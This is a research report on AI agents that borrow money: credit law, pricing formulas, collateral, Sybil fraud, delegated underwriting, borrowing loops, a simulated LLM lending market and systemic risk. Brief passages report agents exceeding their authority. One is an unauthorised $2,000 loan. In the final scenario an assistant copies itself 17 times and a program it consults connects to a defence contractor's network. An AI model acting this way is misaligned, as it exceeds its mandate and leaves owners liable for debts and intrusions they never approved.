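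The EU directive applies to intermediaries that are paid for presenting or preparing loan agreements. A commission from the lender clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a general monthly subscription does, especially if the student pays it mainly for help with email. US broker licensing varies by state, but Regulation B's ban on discrimination also covers businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders or choose lenders for them. An AI company whose assistant refers applicants or chooses lenders every day could be liable if the assistant steers women towards worse loans, even if no employee wrote a rule to that effect.

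A browser assistant that can fill in any form is the hardest case, because its supplier may not have designed it for loans or known that someone used it to apply for one. Requiring every such supplier to hold a broker's licence would be excessive, but a supplier has a weaker case for exemption if it ranks lenders, stores the student's financial details for applications or takes a share of the interest.

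### A signature for every loan or a limit in advance

ClawHub's review recommends explicit human approval before an agent accepts a loan. Agent Treasury (2026), a prototype from a programming competition, requires this when an agent borrows against its deposited crypto. The agent proposes how much to borrow and whom to pay, and the owner must approve the plan before any money moves. A human signature settles whether the owner agreed to the debt, lets a person see the cost, and would satisfy the UK's signature rule. It would also have stopped the unauthorised $2,000 loan to the design firm.

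The case against requiring a person to sign off on each loan is strongest for very small loans. Clawloan, a service that lends USDC to agents without collateral, offers new agents $10 to $50, and $100 to $500 after five successful repayments. The agent's owner sets a borrowing limit in advance. At 20% a year, a $20 loan for a week costs about 8 cents in interest, so a minute of an employee's time to review it would cost the firm more than the interest. People who have to approve many such requests may also stop reading them, and their signatures would then be weak evidence that they had reviewed the loans.

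A preset borrowing limit, like a payment budget, works only if it covers the total across all providers. If the firm caps each loan at $2,000 and the agent takes out five, the firm owes $10,000 before interest. Bank of Bots' limit of five active loans alone does not prevent this. The firm should name the permitted lender in the mandate and set limits on the total balance, the interest rate and the length of each loan.

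For consumers, the limit also has to come with loan terms. The EU directive requires agreement that is specific and informed. A student's general permission to "borrow up to €500 if needed" is hard to reconcile with that requirement, because it sets an amount but no lender, rate or repayment date. If she first signs a credit line with those terms, the agent's later withdrawals are uses of a loan she has already accepted.

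This suggests requiring a human signature when the borrower opens a credit line, and letting the agent draw on it within the agreed limits. Business credit lines and credit cards already work much the same way. A new lender, a higher limit or a higher rate on future borrowing would need another signature, but an agent that needed $20 to finish a job would not have to wait for one.

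## How lenders price, secure and collect agent loans

Once the design firm has signed for its $2,000 credit line, the lender knows who owes the debt. It still has to set an interest rate and find a way to get its money back if the firm doesn't pay. Both depend on how likely the firm is to default and how much the lender could recover if it did.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a lender makes many loans of the same size and length. Each dollar it lends costs it c in funding. A share p of the borrowers default, and the lender recovers a share R of the principal from them. The rest repay with interest at rate r. The lender breaks even when its receipts equal the money it lent plus the cost of funding:

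(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + c

Solving for the interest rate gives:

r = (1 + c − pR) / (1 − p) − 1

With a funding cost of 1% and a default probability of 5%, the lender must charge 6.3% interest if it recovers nothing after a default, but only 2.1% if it recovers 80%. On a $480 loan for a font, those rates come to about $30 and $10 in interest.

These rates cover the whole loan, however short. On a 30-day loan, 6.3% is about 77% a year, which is above the interest caps that many US states set for small consumer loans.

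Good security also reduces what a lender loses by underestimating risk. If the default probability turns out to be 10%, the break-even rate rises to 12.2% with no recovery, but only to 3.3% with 80% recovery. The formula leaves out profit and running costs, which can easily exceed the interest on a $20 loan. It also treats the default rate as fixed, although a high interest rate may drive away honest borrowers and won't deter those who don't intend to repay.

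### Collateral, guarantees and records

Agent Credit is an add-on that lets an agent borrow through Aave, a lending service that runs on blockchains. Aave's depositors put tokens into shared pools, and others borrow from the pools against collateral, assets the lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay. SkillsCat's *Aave Credit Delegation* has the owner's wallet supply the collateral and the agent's wallet receive the loan. In the setup steps on SkillsMP, a directory of agent add-ons, the owner approves a maximum amount once for each token. The agent can then borrow and repay in the owner's name without asking.

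For example, the design firm could deposit $5,000 worth of ether and let its agent borrow up to $2,000 in USDC. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the debt divided by the value of the collateral, would then be at most 40%. If the agent wastes the $2,000, the firm must repay it with interest or lose ether to cover the debt. Aave's depositors are at risk only if the collateral becomes worth less than the debt before anyone sells it.

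The firm can also lose collateral when the agent does nothing wrong. Once the LTV passes a set level, Aave lets outsiders repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. If that level is 80% and the agent has borrowed $2,000, a fall in the ether's value from $5,000 to $2,500 would reach it. The separate limit for each token adds to the risk, because a firm that approves $2,000 in each of two stablecoins has permitted $4,000 of debt, which would bring the LTV to 80% on the first day. Aave would probably stop the agent slightly short of that, but the firm would have almost no margin.

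Agent Credit is supposed to check the risk of liquidation before it borrows. ClawHub's security review, *Agent Credit*, found that some of the tool's safety controls and its handling of private keys are weaker than the documentation implies. A second ClawHub scan warned that the agent could borrow with more liquidation risk than its owner expected. The reviewers recommend very small limits, a separate wallet holding little money, and withdrawing the agent's permission to borrow whenever it is idle. This stops new loans but does not cancel an existing debt.

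An agent can also borrow against collateral in its own wallet, which limits the loss to the funds placed there. MetaMask's *Lend and borrow with Aave V3* explains how an agent does this with MetaMask's Agent Wallet. The wallet has no special command for borrowing on Aave, so the agent sends the request as an ordinary transaction. A firm that wants to prevent borrowing therefore has to restrict which blockchain programs the wallet can interact with.

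Floe, another lender, goes further and requires a cash deposit larger than the loan. In an example from Floe's *Agent Operators*, an agent deposits $10,000 in USDC to borrow $9,500, and gets the deposit back when it repays. Both sums are in the same stablecoin, so a change in price cannot make the deposit too small. But the agent could have spent its own $10,000 instead, so such a loan does little to help an agent that is short of money.

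Natural, a San Francisco payments company, plans to lend on a company's credit. Its launch post described a product that would let agents spend without a pre-funded account. PYMNTS's *Natural Raises $30 Million to Build Payment Rails for AI Agents* reported that the product, called Credit, would let companies issue credit lines for agents and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Natural Launches Card Payments for Businesses Using AI Agents* covered two other Natural products released in October and November, but Credit had apparently not launched by then.

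Natural (2026) announced in August that the investment firm Upper90 would provide it with a credit facility of up to $100 million, partly to fund lending to companies. Natural has not published the terms or named anyone who would guarantee the companies' debts. If it follows common practice, it will often require a guarantee from an owner or parent company. Finder's *Best Business Lines of Credit With No Personal Guarantee (2026)* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve report in which 59% of small businesses with debt had used a personal guarantee to secure it. If a debt is guaranteed, the guarantor pays what the company can't, so Natural loses money only if both fail to pay, and Upper90 loses money only if Natural then can't repay the facility.

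ClawCredit bases its lending on the agent's record. It gives agents credit to buy services through x402, so they don't need to hold crypto first. According to Playbooks' *claw-credit*, an agent gets its first credit line after an audit of its code and then builds a credit history by using services. If an agent defaults, ClawCredit or whoever funds it has no collateral to sell and bears the loss, unless the agent's operator has separately promised to repay.

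| Design | What backs the loan | Who pays if the agent doesn't | When the lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Credit | The owner's crypto on Aave | The owner | When the collateral falls below the debt before anyone sells it |
| Floe's stablecoin loan | A deposit larger than the loan | Whoever funded the deposit | When the debt with interest exceeds the deposit |
| Company line with a guarantor | The company's promise and the guarantor's assets | The company, then the guarantor | When neither can pay |
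| ClawCredit | The agent's code audit and record | Nobody, unless the operator promised to | As soon as the agent stops paying |

A code audit may show that an agent is well built, but it doesn't show that anyone has the money to repay. The first three designs mainly raise the share a lender recovers after a default. ClawCredit has to keep defaults rare, so it depends much more on estimating risk correctly.

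### Estimating the risk

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) sets out a way to price an agent's failures. Its Agentic Risk Standard insures people who hire agents, but the calculation also applies to loans, because lenders too hand over money before knowing the outcome.

In one example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. A third party holds the agent's $2 fee in escrow until the job succeeds. An underwriter, which takes on the risk, charges the customer a $0.20 premium and requires the agent's provider to post $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter covers the rest of the customer's loss up to the policy's limit.

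The underwriter doesn't know the true probability of failure, p. It has a test that misses a share fn of failures (false negatives) and wrongly flags a share fp of good jobs (false positives). Its estimate of the risk is:

estimated risk = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

Suppose the true risk of failure is 2%, and the test misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good jobs. The failures it catches add 1.8 percentage points to the estimated risk and the false alarms add 4.9, for a total of 6.7%. That is more than three times the true risk, mostly because good jobs are far more common than bad ones.

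The estimate then determines the collateral and the premium. For a job that involves an amount M, the formulas are:

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(estimated risk − m)))

premium = estimated risk × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

In the first formula, collateral rises with estimated risk along an S-shaped curve. It reaches half of M when the estimated risk equals m, and s sets how sharply it rises around that point. In the second, λ is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. If λ is zero, the premium just covers the loss the underwriter expects after taking the collateral. That premium is close to the break-even rate for a loan with no funding cost. The loan rate is slightly higher because a lender collects interest only from borrowers who repay, while the underwriter collects its premium from everyone in advance.

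For a $1,000 job with m at 20%, s at 10 and no margin, an accurate estimate of 2% leads to $142 of collateral and a $17 premium. The mistaken estimate of 6.7% raises them to $209 and $53. A customer who correctly expects to lose $20 on average would accept the $17 premium but refuse the $53 one, so false alarms can drive away the safest business. An underwriter that has measured its error rates could correct for them on average, since (6.7% − 5%) / (1 − 10% − 5%) gives the true 2%.

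Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure risk of 15%. They assumed providers would be less willing to take part as collateral rose. If a provider refused to post collateral, half the customers went ahead without cover and the rest cancelled.

With perfect risk estimates and no margin, customers bought insurance in 44.6% of jobs, and their losses were 61% lower than without any insurance. When the margin rose to 100%, they bought it in 12.6% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower. The collateral requirement also stopped some bad jobs from going ahead, which cut failures by between 12% and 23%. The size of this cut had no clear link to the margin.

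The underwriter finished $1,412 in debt with no margin, $3,419 ahead with a 10% margin, and $9,431 ahead with a 60% margin. Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a positive margin to stay solvent. The conclusion is sensible, but the $1,412 loss is probably bad luck, because the premium formula gives an average profit of exactly zero with no margin and each result comes from a single set of random draws.

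Missed risks did far more damage. An underwriter that missed every failure, with no false alarms, charged nothing for its cover. Take-up rose to 82%, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Customers had some of their best results in runs like this, with losses up to 91% lower, because the underwriter paid for those losses instead. A lender that made the same mistake could see demand for its loans rise while it ran out of money.

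The researchers varied the collateral curve and found that early, gradual requirements prevented 31% of failures, while late, steep ones prevented only 7%. Their figures on how estimation errors affect failures are less useful, because the researchers call a reduction of about 19% the highest and then report reductions of 40% to 42%.

The percentages should not guide a real lender's prices. Hua and colleagues say they did not calibrate the simulation to real markets, and their measure of customers' losses leaves out the premiums customers paid. Three of the seven researchers also work for companies in the agent business, t54.ai and Virtuals ACP. The simulation is more useful for showing which errors can bankrupt an underwriter.

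### Why a good record is weak security

A default stays on a person's credit record for years, but an agent's operator can abandon the agent and create another in minutes. A 90-day ban on new loans, like the one Bank of Bots applies, does little to deter an operator who can return the same day under a new name.

Suppose a lender gives every new agent a $500 credit line. A fraudster creates 100 agents, borrows the maximum through each and disappears, leaving $50,000 unpaid. This is a Sybil attack, in which one borrower poses as many.

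The lender could try to recover the loss through the interest it charges honest borrowers. If it also lends $500 each to 1,900 honest agents that repay, 5% of its borrowers default, and the break-even rate is the same 6.3% as before. Each honest agent pays about $32 in interest, and together they cover the $50,000 loss and the lender's $10,000 funding cost. But no interest rate is sure to cover the losses, because a fraudster can raise the default rate by creating more agents. If the next fraudster created 1,000, more than a third of the loans would fail and the break-even rate would rise to 54%.

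Lenders such as Clawloan start with small loans and raise the limit after several repayments. At 20% a year, five one-week loans of $50 cost less than $1 in interest. A fraudster could repay those, qualify for a loan of up to $500, and default on it. ClawKit, a directory of agent add-ons, tells users to register an identity for their agent first, but registering may cost very little. Liquidity providers fund Clawloan's loans in return for a share of the agents' profits, and would presumably bear the losses.

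ClawCredit's code audit has a similar weakness, because 100 copies of a well-written agent could pass 100 audits unless the auditor notices they are the same. Limiting the credit to x402 services makes it harder for a fraudster to steal cash, but he could set up his own service and have the agents buy from it. Circular payments are already common on Base, so this would probably be easy to arrange.

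A popularity score is weaker still. Playbooks' *agent-credit-system skill* describes KarmaBank, which lends 50 to 1,000 USDC at zero interest according to an agent's karma on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fake accounts could raise each other's karma. Because the loans earn no interest, even one default leaves the lender with a net loss.

A wallet's financial history is harder to fake. *zLend* (G N, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores crypto wallets by reconstructing their daily balances from past transfers. It assesses stablecoins separately, because a wallet with $200,000 in a volatile token and $30 in stablecoins may struggle to repay $100 next week. To get the top rating for a $100 loan, a wallet must have held enough stablecoins to cover the loan on at least 80% of the past 30 days. It also must not have recently emptied its balance or lost more than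 35% from its peak, and its cash flow must not be declining.

But these criteria measure whether a wallet could repay, not whether its owner will. A fraudster could put $100 into each of 100 wallets, wait a month, borrow $100 through each and keep both the loans and the deposits. At 5% a year, tying up $10,000 for 30 days costs about $41. The tests G N and colleagues report show how the ratings respond to different settings, but not whether highly rated wallets repay. Four of their six reference wallets changed rating when the loan size varied between $10 and $25,000.

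The most direct remedy is to set one credit limit per verified principal instead of per agent. The fraudster's 100 agents would share a single $500 line, and he would need 100 real or stolen identities to borrow $50,000. Verification removes some of the speed and privacy that attract people to crypto loans, but it gives the lender someone to sue if an agent defaults.

### Borrowing on a sponsor's credit

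Some crypto lenders rely on people with money at stake to choose the borrowers. G N and colleagues explain that backers on Goldfinch investigate a borrower and put up capital that absorbs the first losses. If backers provide $200,000 of a $1 million pool, a $50,000 default comes out of their share, and the other lenders lose nothing. Professional managers play much the same role in Maple's lending pools.

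*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, May 2026) adapts this idea for borrowers who use pseudonyms, as agents often do. A new borrower can join only if an existing one gives up part of its credit. A few highly creditworthy "seed" accounts provide the first credit. Everyone else has exactly one sponsor, so every borrower can be traced back to a seed.

For example, a seed with a $10,000 credit budget passes $2,000 to a studio. The studio has earned another $100 of credit by repaying earlier loans, and it passes $500 to a new agent. Each account can borrow whatever it has not passed on: $8,000 for the seed, $1,600 for the studio and $500 for the agent. The total is $10,100, the seed's original budget plus the $100 the studio earned.

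Estevez proves that sponsors can move credit around but can never create more of it. If the operator splits the agent into 100 identities, they must share the same $500, an average of $5 each. The fraudster in the earlier example could borrow $50,000 because the lender gave each new identity its own $500.

While a loan is outstanding, the sponsor cannot withdraw the credit that supports it. For example, if a studio sponsors an agent with $500 of credit and the agent borrows $480, the studio can withdraw only the remaining $20.

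Suppose the agent then defaults. It has no earned credit to cancel, so the protocol reduces the studio's grant to the agent from $500 to $20. It then cancels the studio's $100 of earned credit and deducts the remaining $380 from both the seed's grant to the studio, which falls to $1,620, and the seed's budget, which falls to $9,620. The studio can still borrow $1,600 and the seed $8,000, but neither can ever reclaim the credit that the agent used. Total credit falls by $480, and borrowers outside this chain lose nothing.

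However, the studio and the seed have lost only the ability to borrow. The protocol's lenders supplied the $480 in cash, and they bear that loss unless interest from other borrowers covers it. A sponsor who doesn't plan to borrow therefore has less reason to choose carefully than a Goldfinch backer, who loses money.

The interest has two parts. The first part pays lenders for expected defaults, using the break-even formula with no funding cost and no recovery. At a 5% default risk, this part is 5.3%, or about $25 on the $480 loan. The second part pays sponsors for the credit that the loan ties up, at a rate that falls as the seeds pass on more of their budgets. At 8% a year, a one-month loan would earn the studio $3.20 and the seed $2.53. The seed gets less because the studio's earned credit would absorb the first $100 of a loss.

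The design also guards against borrowers who repay a few loans to qualify for a bigger one and then default. A repayment may not raise the agent's credit by more than the interest it paid for default risk. An agent that has paid $25 of this interest can gain at most $25 of credit, so it can't profit by building up credit and defaulting. The rule also makes credit grow slowly for honest borrowers. At the same default risk, an agent that always borrows and repays its full limit needs 14 loans to double that limit. The rule doesn't stop a newcomer from taking the original $500 and leaving, which only a careful sponsor can prevent.

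The proofs depend on some large assumptions. Someone must choose seeds that are in fact creditworthy. Default risk is an input to the model, so the lender still needs a way to estimate it. Estevez also leaves out recoveries, running costs, many borrowers defaulting together, and sponsors who conspire with borrowers. A dishonest studio could pass all its credit to fake agents and let them default. The lenders would lose that money, although the studio could steal no more this way than by borrowing it directly.

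### What a lender can seize

A lender can seize an agent's wallet most easily if it prepares before paying out the loan. It can hold the collateral in a contract that releases the tokens when the loan is repaid, or transfers them to the lender if the loan is still unpaid after the due date. Code can detect a missed payment much more easily than it can assess whether an agent did a job well. The lender can also require its own signature on payments from the wallet, or restrict the loan to purchases from certain sellers, so the agent cannot send the money elsewhere.

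Without such preparation, the lender needs the operator's cooperation or a court. Most US states have updated their commercial codes so that a lender can take crypto tokens as security. Under these codes, a lender that controls the tokens generally ranks ahead of one that has only filed a public notice of its claim. A 2025 UK law confirmed that digital assets can be property.

The lender has to transfer the tokens to an address that only it controls. Seizing a copy of the private key isn't enough, because the operator may have another copy and move the tokens first. A court can order the operator to hand over the tokens and punish a refusal. A freeze by a stablecoin's issuer would stop the operator from moving the tokens, but it would not by itself repay the lender.

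The lender could also claim the agent's income. If an agent earns $50 a day from selling data and the loan contract sends 20% of each sale to the lender, a debt of $510 would take 51 days to clear. But the operator could cut off these payments by giving customers a new payment address or by no longer running the agent. A lender to an ordinary company can often collect the company's unpaid invoices after a default. An agent that sells through x402 has few unpaid invoices, because its customers pay before they receive anything.

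The agent itself is usually worth little to a lender. The firm may rent the AI model under a contract it cannot transfer. The agent's instructions and stored memories may be useful only to the firm, and may contain clients' private information. A lender that took over the agent and ran it for profit would become its operator and be responsible for what it did next.

That leaves the assets of whoever owes the debt. If the design firm is liable, the lender can sue it and then collect from its bank account or other property. The lender can also pursue a guarantor.

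Even a clear legal claim may not be worth pursuing if the loan is small. If suing for $480 costs $100 and the lender collects the full amount half the time, its average recovery after costs is $140, or 29% of the loan. With the earlier funding cost and default risk, that recovery lowers the break-even rate from 6.3% to 4.8%. For a $20 loan, suing would cost more than the debt, so the lender should assume it will recover only what its code can take.

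Bankruptcy can also interfere with collection. When a US company files for bankruptcy, the law automatically stops most attempts to collect from it. A lender with collateral keeps its claim but normally needs the court's permission to take the assets. A contract that transfers the firm's tokens on the due date would do so without that permission, and the court could order the lender to return them.

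## How agent borrowing could expand credit and spread losses

A default on a $480 loan costs one lender a small sum. Losses could spread much further if thousands of agents borrowed against the same assets and reacted to trouble in the same way. Agent borrowing could also add to the money supply, but only if the lender is a bank or a similar institution.

### New money, existing coins and time to pay

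If a bank provides the design firm's $2,000 credit line and the agent draws $480 for a font, the bank creates that money. It records a $480 loan to the firm, and the font seller ends up with a $480 deposit. No other customer's balance falls, so the money supply rises by $480 until the firm repays.

Because banks can do this, they face the strictest rules. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and it must fund part of its lending with capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the international minimum of 8%, a $2,000 loan counted at its full value requires $160 of capital, before any extra buffers.

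A crypto lending pool such as Aave lends stablecoins that its depositors already own. When the agent borrows $480 from the pool, total debt rises by $480 but the number of coins stays the same. An online lender that isn't a bank also lends money it already has. Bank capital requirements do not apply to either. The lender may need a licence, depending on the place and the borrower, but a pool that runs as code on a blockchain may have no obvious company to license.

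The issuers of the main dollar stablecoins cannot create coins just to lend them out, because the GENIUS Act requires a licensed issuer to hold at least a dollar of safe reserves for every coin. Some other stablecoins are created through lending. DAI, for example, is created when someone borrows it against crypto collateral, which makes that loan more like a bank's.

Agents could also give each other time to pay. Suppose the font seller's agent gives the design firm 30 days to pay its $480. The seller's agent owes $480 to a hosting company, which owes $480 to a data supplier. These agents have created $1,440 of debt without creating any money. If the firm pays, the same $480 can settle all three debts in turn. If it doesn't, the data supplier may lose money because of a firm it has never dealt with. Businesses in the United States and the UK generally need no licence to sell to each other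 on credit, so contract law mainly governs these debts. Such chains are probably rare among agents today, because x402 sellers require payment before they deliver.

### The borrowing loop

An agent can turn a small deposit into a much larger debt by borrowing against it, buying more collateral and borrowing again. Suppose it deposits $100 of ether in a pool that lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. The agent borrows $75, buys more ether and deposits that too. It can then borrow another $56.25, and so on.

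With starting capital C and a loan-to-value ratio L, the total collateral is:

C + CL + CL² + … = C / (1 − L)

The debt is the collateral minus the starting capital, or CL / (1 − L).

| Loans taken | Collateral | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175 | $75 |
| 2 | $231 | $131 |
| 5 | $329 | $229 |
| 10 | $383 | $283 |
| No limit | $400 | $300 |

If whoever sells the ether deposits the stablecoins back into the pool, the pool can lend them again, so the loop may create $300 of debt from the original $75.

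A 20% fall in the price of ether cuts the collateral from $400 to $320 and raises the loan-to-value ratio to 93.75%. The ratio would rise as much for an agent that took one $75 loan and kept the coins. But that agent would lose $20, while the looping agent would lose $80 of its original $100. The looping agent also has four times as much collateral that may need to be sold.

Lenders normally act well before that point. If the pool allows forced sales once the ratio passes 80%, a price fall of just over 6.25% triggers them. The agent's collateral is then worth $375, and selling $75 of ether to repay debt brings the ratio back to 75%.

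If the price drops the full 20% before anyone acts, the lender can lose money even though the collateral is still worth more than the debt. If the outsiders who repay the debt take an 8% reward in extra collateral, the $320 of ether covers only $296.30 of debt, leaving $3.70 unpaid.

Forced sales can also set off more forced sales. Suppose 100 of these agents each have to sell $75 of ether, for a total of $7,500, into an automated trading pool that holds $100,000 of ether and $100,000 of stablecoins. Such pools commonly set the price from the ratio of the two. Adding 7.5% more ether lowers the price by another 13.5%, for a total fall of about 19%. Agents that had borrowed 65% of their collateral's value now pass 80% as well, and their sales push the price down further.

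Traders would normally buy the cheap ether and bring the price back towards the level in other markets. This correction would be weaker if the traders were also agents, selling in response to the same signal. Such losses can happen without AI. In March 2020, ether lost more than a third of its value in a day, and the resulting sales left the crypto lender MakerDAO with several million dollars of uncovered debt. Agents could make loops more common because software can easily take out ten loans in a row, which a person would find tedious.

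### A simulated lending market

Agents may also make similar borrowing decisions for reasons unrelated to prices. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested whether the order of options in a menu could change total borrowing in a market.

Each simulated market had 15 borrowers, five running on each of three small AI models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Their instructions were opportunistic, neutral or cautious. Each borrower started with 5 to 15 tokens worth $100 each and debt equal to 25% to 55% of its tokens' total value. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could borrow to buy more tokens, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing. New borrowing could not take a borrower's debt above 70% of the value of its collateral.

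Li ran 12 pairs of markets. Both markets in a pair began with the same accounts and received the same news. In one, every borrower saw the three actions in the same order. In the other, Li spread all six possible orders among the borrowers. The order gave borrowers no useful information.

The listing order still changed how much debt the markets ended with. All four markets that listed borrowing first ended with more than their mixed partners, and all four that listed selling first ended with less. If the order had no effect, only 2 of the 8,100 possible ways of assigning the orders would have produced a difference this large.

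| Average per market | Borrowing listed first | Selling listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in debt | $5,559 | $1,792 |
| Final debt | $11,435 | $7,218 |
| Lenders' loss if the token price fell 30% | $630 | $151 |

Final debt was 58% higher where borrowing came first, but the estimated loss was about four times as high. Lenders lose money only on borrowers above a certain loan-to-value ratio, and the extra debt pushed more borrowers above it. The debt did not become consistently more unequal among borrowers.

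Across all 12 pairs, debt grew by almost the same amount on average in markets with a shared menu and markets with mixed menus. But the results varied about twice as much with a shared menu, because its bias pushed everyone in a market the same way, while the biases in a mixed market partly cancelled out.

The 70% cap removed more than half of the difference in borrowing, but almost none of the difference in repayment. It could block a purchase, but no rule required borrowers to sell tokens before a forced sale. The cap also used the market's own token price, which rose whenever someone bought, so one borrower's purchase let all the others borrow more. In the markets that listed borrowing first, 16 borrowers ended with debts above 70% of their collateral's value at the outside price. When Li replayed the same requests with a cap based on the outside price, none did.

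Decisions varied less than the mix of AI models would suggest. Llama made 86% of the purchases on credit and all the sales, while Qwen never traded. In a separate test of single decisions, moving borrowing from last to first on the menu raised requests to borrow by 27 percentage points, about as much as changing the instructions from neutral to opportunistic. In a later test, a revised prompt roughly halved the effect of menu order.

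In markets with price-relevant news, the larger models (Llama 3.2 90B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemini 4 Argon) showed about a quarter of the effect that the small models did. Their debt still changed, but the difference in estimated losses could have been due to chance.

The simulation does not show that AI agents borrow too much. Debt grew in every market, but borrowers paid no interest and could not use their cash to repay, and the simulation had no human borrowers for comparison. No forced sales or losses occurred during the runs. The losses in the table come from a price fall that Li applied afterwards, with borrowers taking no action in response. Li also chose most of the analyses of the cap and the losses after seeing the main results.

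The result is most relevant to popular add-ons. If thousands of agents install the same borrowing tool, its designer may influence all of them through a detail as minor as the order of a list. A lender that checked only whether its borrowers used different AI models would miss this shared influence.

### Warnings about agents acting alike

Financial authorities worry about the same kind of shared reaction on a larger scale. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian (2026) expects future sudden crashes to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at the same time. He adds that well-governed AI could also offset human biases and make decisions more varied.

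The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looked at this risk in November and warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings and pressure on liquidity, the supply of ready cash (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

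Lenders may also act alike. Mills points out that firms using similar models to assess borrowers could all withdraw from the same group of customers at once. After a single change to a widely used model, several lenders could close the design firm's credit lines in the same week.

Agents that each behave sensibly can together disrupt a payment system. SUERF's *From prompts to payments* describes an experiment in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash during the day. When an urgent payment seemed possible, the agent usually delayed small, non-urgent ones to keep a reserve, as a careful human would. But banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so if every bank's agent held back at the same time, each would be waiting for the others. The IMF staff note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) cites a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements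 that herding could synchronise demand for liquidity and congest payment systems.

Some firms told the Mills review that agents that can move savings instantly could make banks more fragile. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte said agents reacting to the same signals could speed up a bank run, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

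International liquidity rules assume that a bank in difficulty loses about 5% of its most stable insured deposits in 30 days. For a bank with £10 billion of these deposits, that is £500 million. If agents managed a tenth of them and all moved the money in one afternoon, the bank would lose £1 billion. Agents might do this for an extra 0.1% of interest, without the fear that usually drives a run by human depositors.

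Most of the money would go to other banks, but the bank that lost it would have to replace it, probably at a higher price. Mills expects that this could make loans more expensive for households and businesses, and says building societies and credit unions need particular attention. Agents that manage savings could therefore reduce the supply of credit while agents that borrow increase the demand for it.

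These warnings are based mostly on reasoning rather than reports of damage. The Financial Policy Committee found that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that would present systemic risk, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. But the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee expects the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank and other authorities are developing simulations of herding among trading agents, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

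Bank runs can be fast even without agents, as when customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. That run doesn't show that agents would make fast runs more common. For now, restrictions like Citi's ban on outside agents limit how much money agents can move.

Agent lending is tiny, though nobody has a reliable total. Even if 100,000 agents each borrowed Clawloan's maximum of $500, they would owe $50 million, or about 0.0004% of the more than $12 trillion that US banks have lent. Agent lending would have to grow enormously before defaults could threaten a large bank, though they could threaten a small crypto pool much sooner.

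### Limits for a whole market

One credit limit per verified principal guards a lender against fake identities, but it does not account for what the principal owes other lenders. Delegated underwriting has the same gap, because it limits total credit within one protocol but not across several.

Lenders would need a shared record of agent debt to enforce a combined limit. Existing registers may miss small loans. The euro area's central register of company loans, for example, generally starts at €25,000 per borrower. Reporting every loan could also cost more than the smallest loans earn in interest, so it makes more sense for lenders to report each principal's total once a day. Competitors might learn how much a firm borrows, though, unless the register restricts access.

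The record should also include the AI model and the borrowing tool behind the debt. Adrian wants supervisors to map such dependencies and run stress tests that reflect the speed of AI decisions. Li's results suggest measuring the amount borrowed through each model rather than the number of agents that use it. In that simulation, each model ran a third of the borrowers, but one accounted for most of the borrowing.

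A cap on re-borrowing would limit loops directly. If the pool stopped the agent after two loans, its debt would be $131 instead of $300. Lowering the loan-to-value limit from 75% to 50% would hold the debt to $100 however many loans the agent took. The lower limit is easier to enforce, because a pool can measure the collateral but may have no record of whether the agent bought it with a loan from another pool. But it also restricts borrowers who never loop. More simply, the design firm can have its agent's wallet block purchases of ether with borrowed money, since an agent that buys fonts has no reason to make them.

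Lenders should also value collateral at an outside price, which would have removed the riskiest positions in Li's simulation. In Li's tests of forced sales with a 20% price fall, lenders lost money only when the simulated market's own price triggered the sales, because each sale lowered that price and triggered more sales. But the outside price has to be current, or the lender may keep lending against collateral that has already lost its value.

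Delays are harder to get right. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest human approval for large or risky transactions, and "kill switches" that restrict agents in stages. But they also cite the Bank of England's concern that waiting for approval could worsen a shortage of cash or make a hedge less effective. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, considers it unrealistic to rely on a human for every agent action, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

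A delay should therefore depend on what the agent is doing. A one-hour wait before a new loan gives a lender time to notice a sudden rise in borrowing and does little harm to most firms. The same wait before a repayment could cause the forced sale the agent was trying to avoid, so repayments and extra collateral should go through at once. For savings, a bank could offer a slightly better rate on accounts that require a day's notice. The Bank of England is also considering whether to build public goals into agents' objectives. For instance, a savings agent might move money only when the gain exceeds a set amount, so that it doesn't empty an account over a 0.1% difference.

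## Legal entities for agents that own assets

When the design firm's agent borrows, the firm owes the debt because the agent can't owe anything. Some scholars want to give the agent a company of its own, which could own the stablecoins, sign the credit agreement and be sued for the debt. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such a company.

### Thin and thick identity

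Before a court can hold anybody responsible for an AI's action, it has to establish which AI acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults programs from several other companies, and one of them connects to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI visits three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

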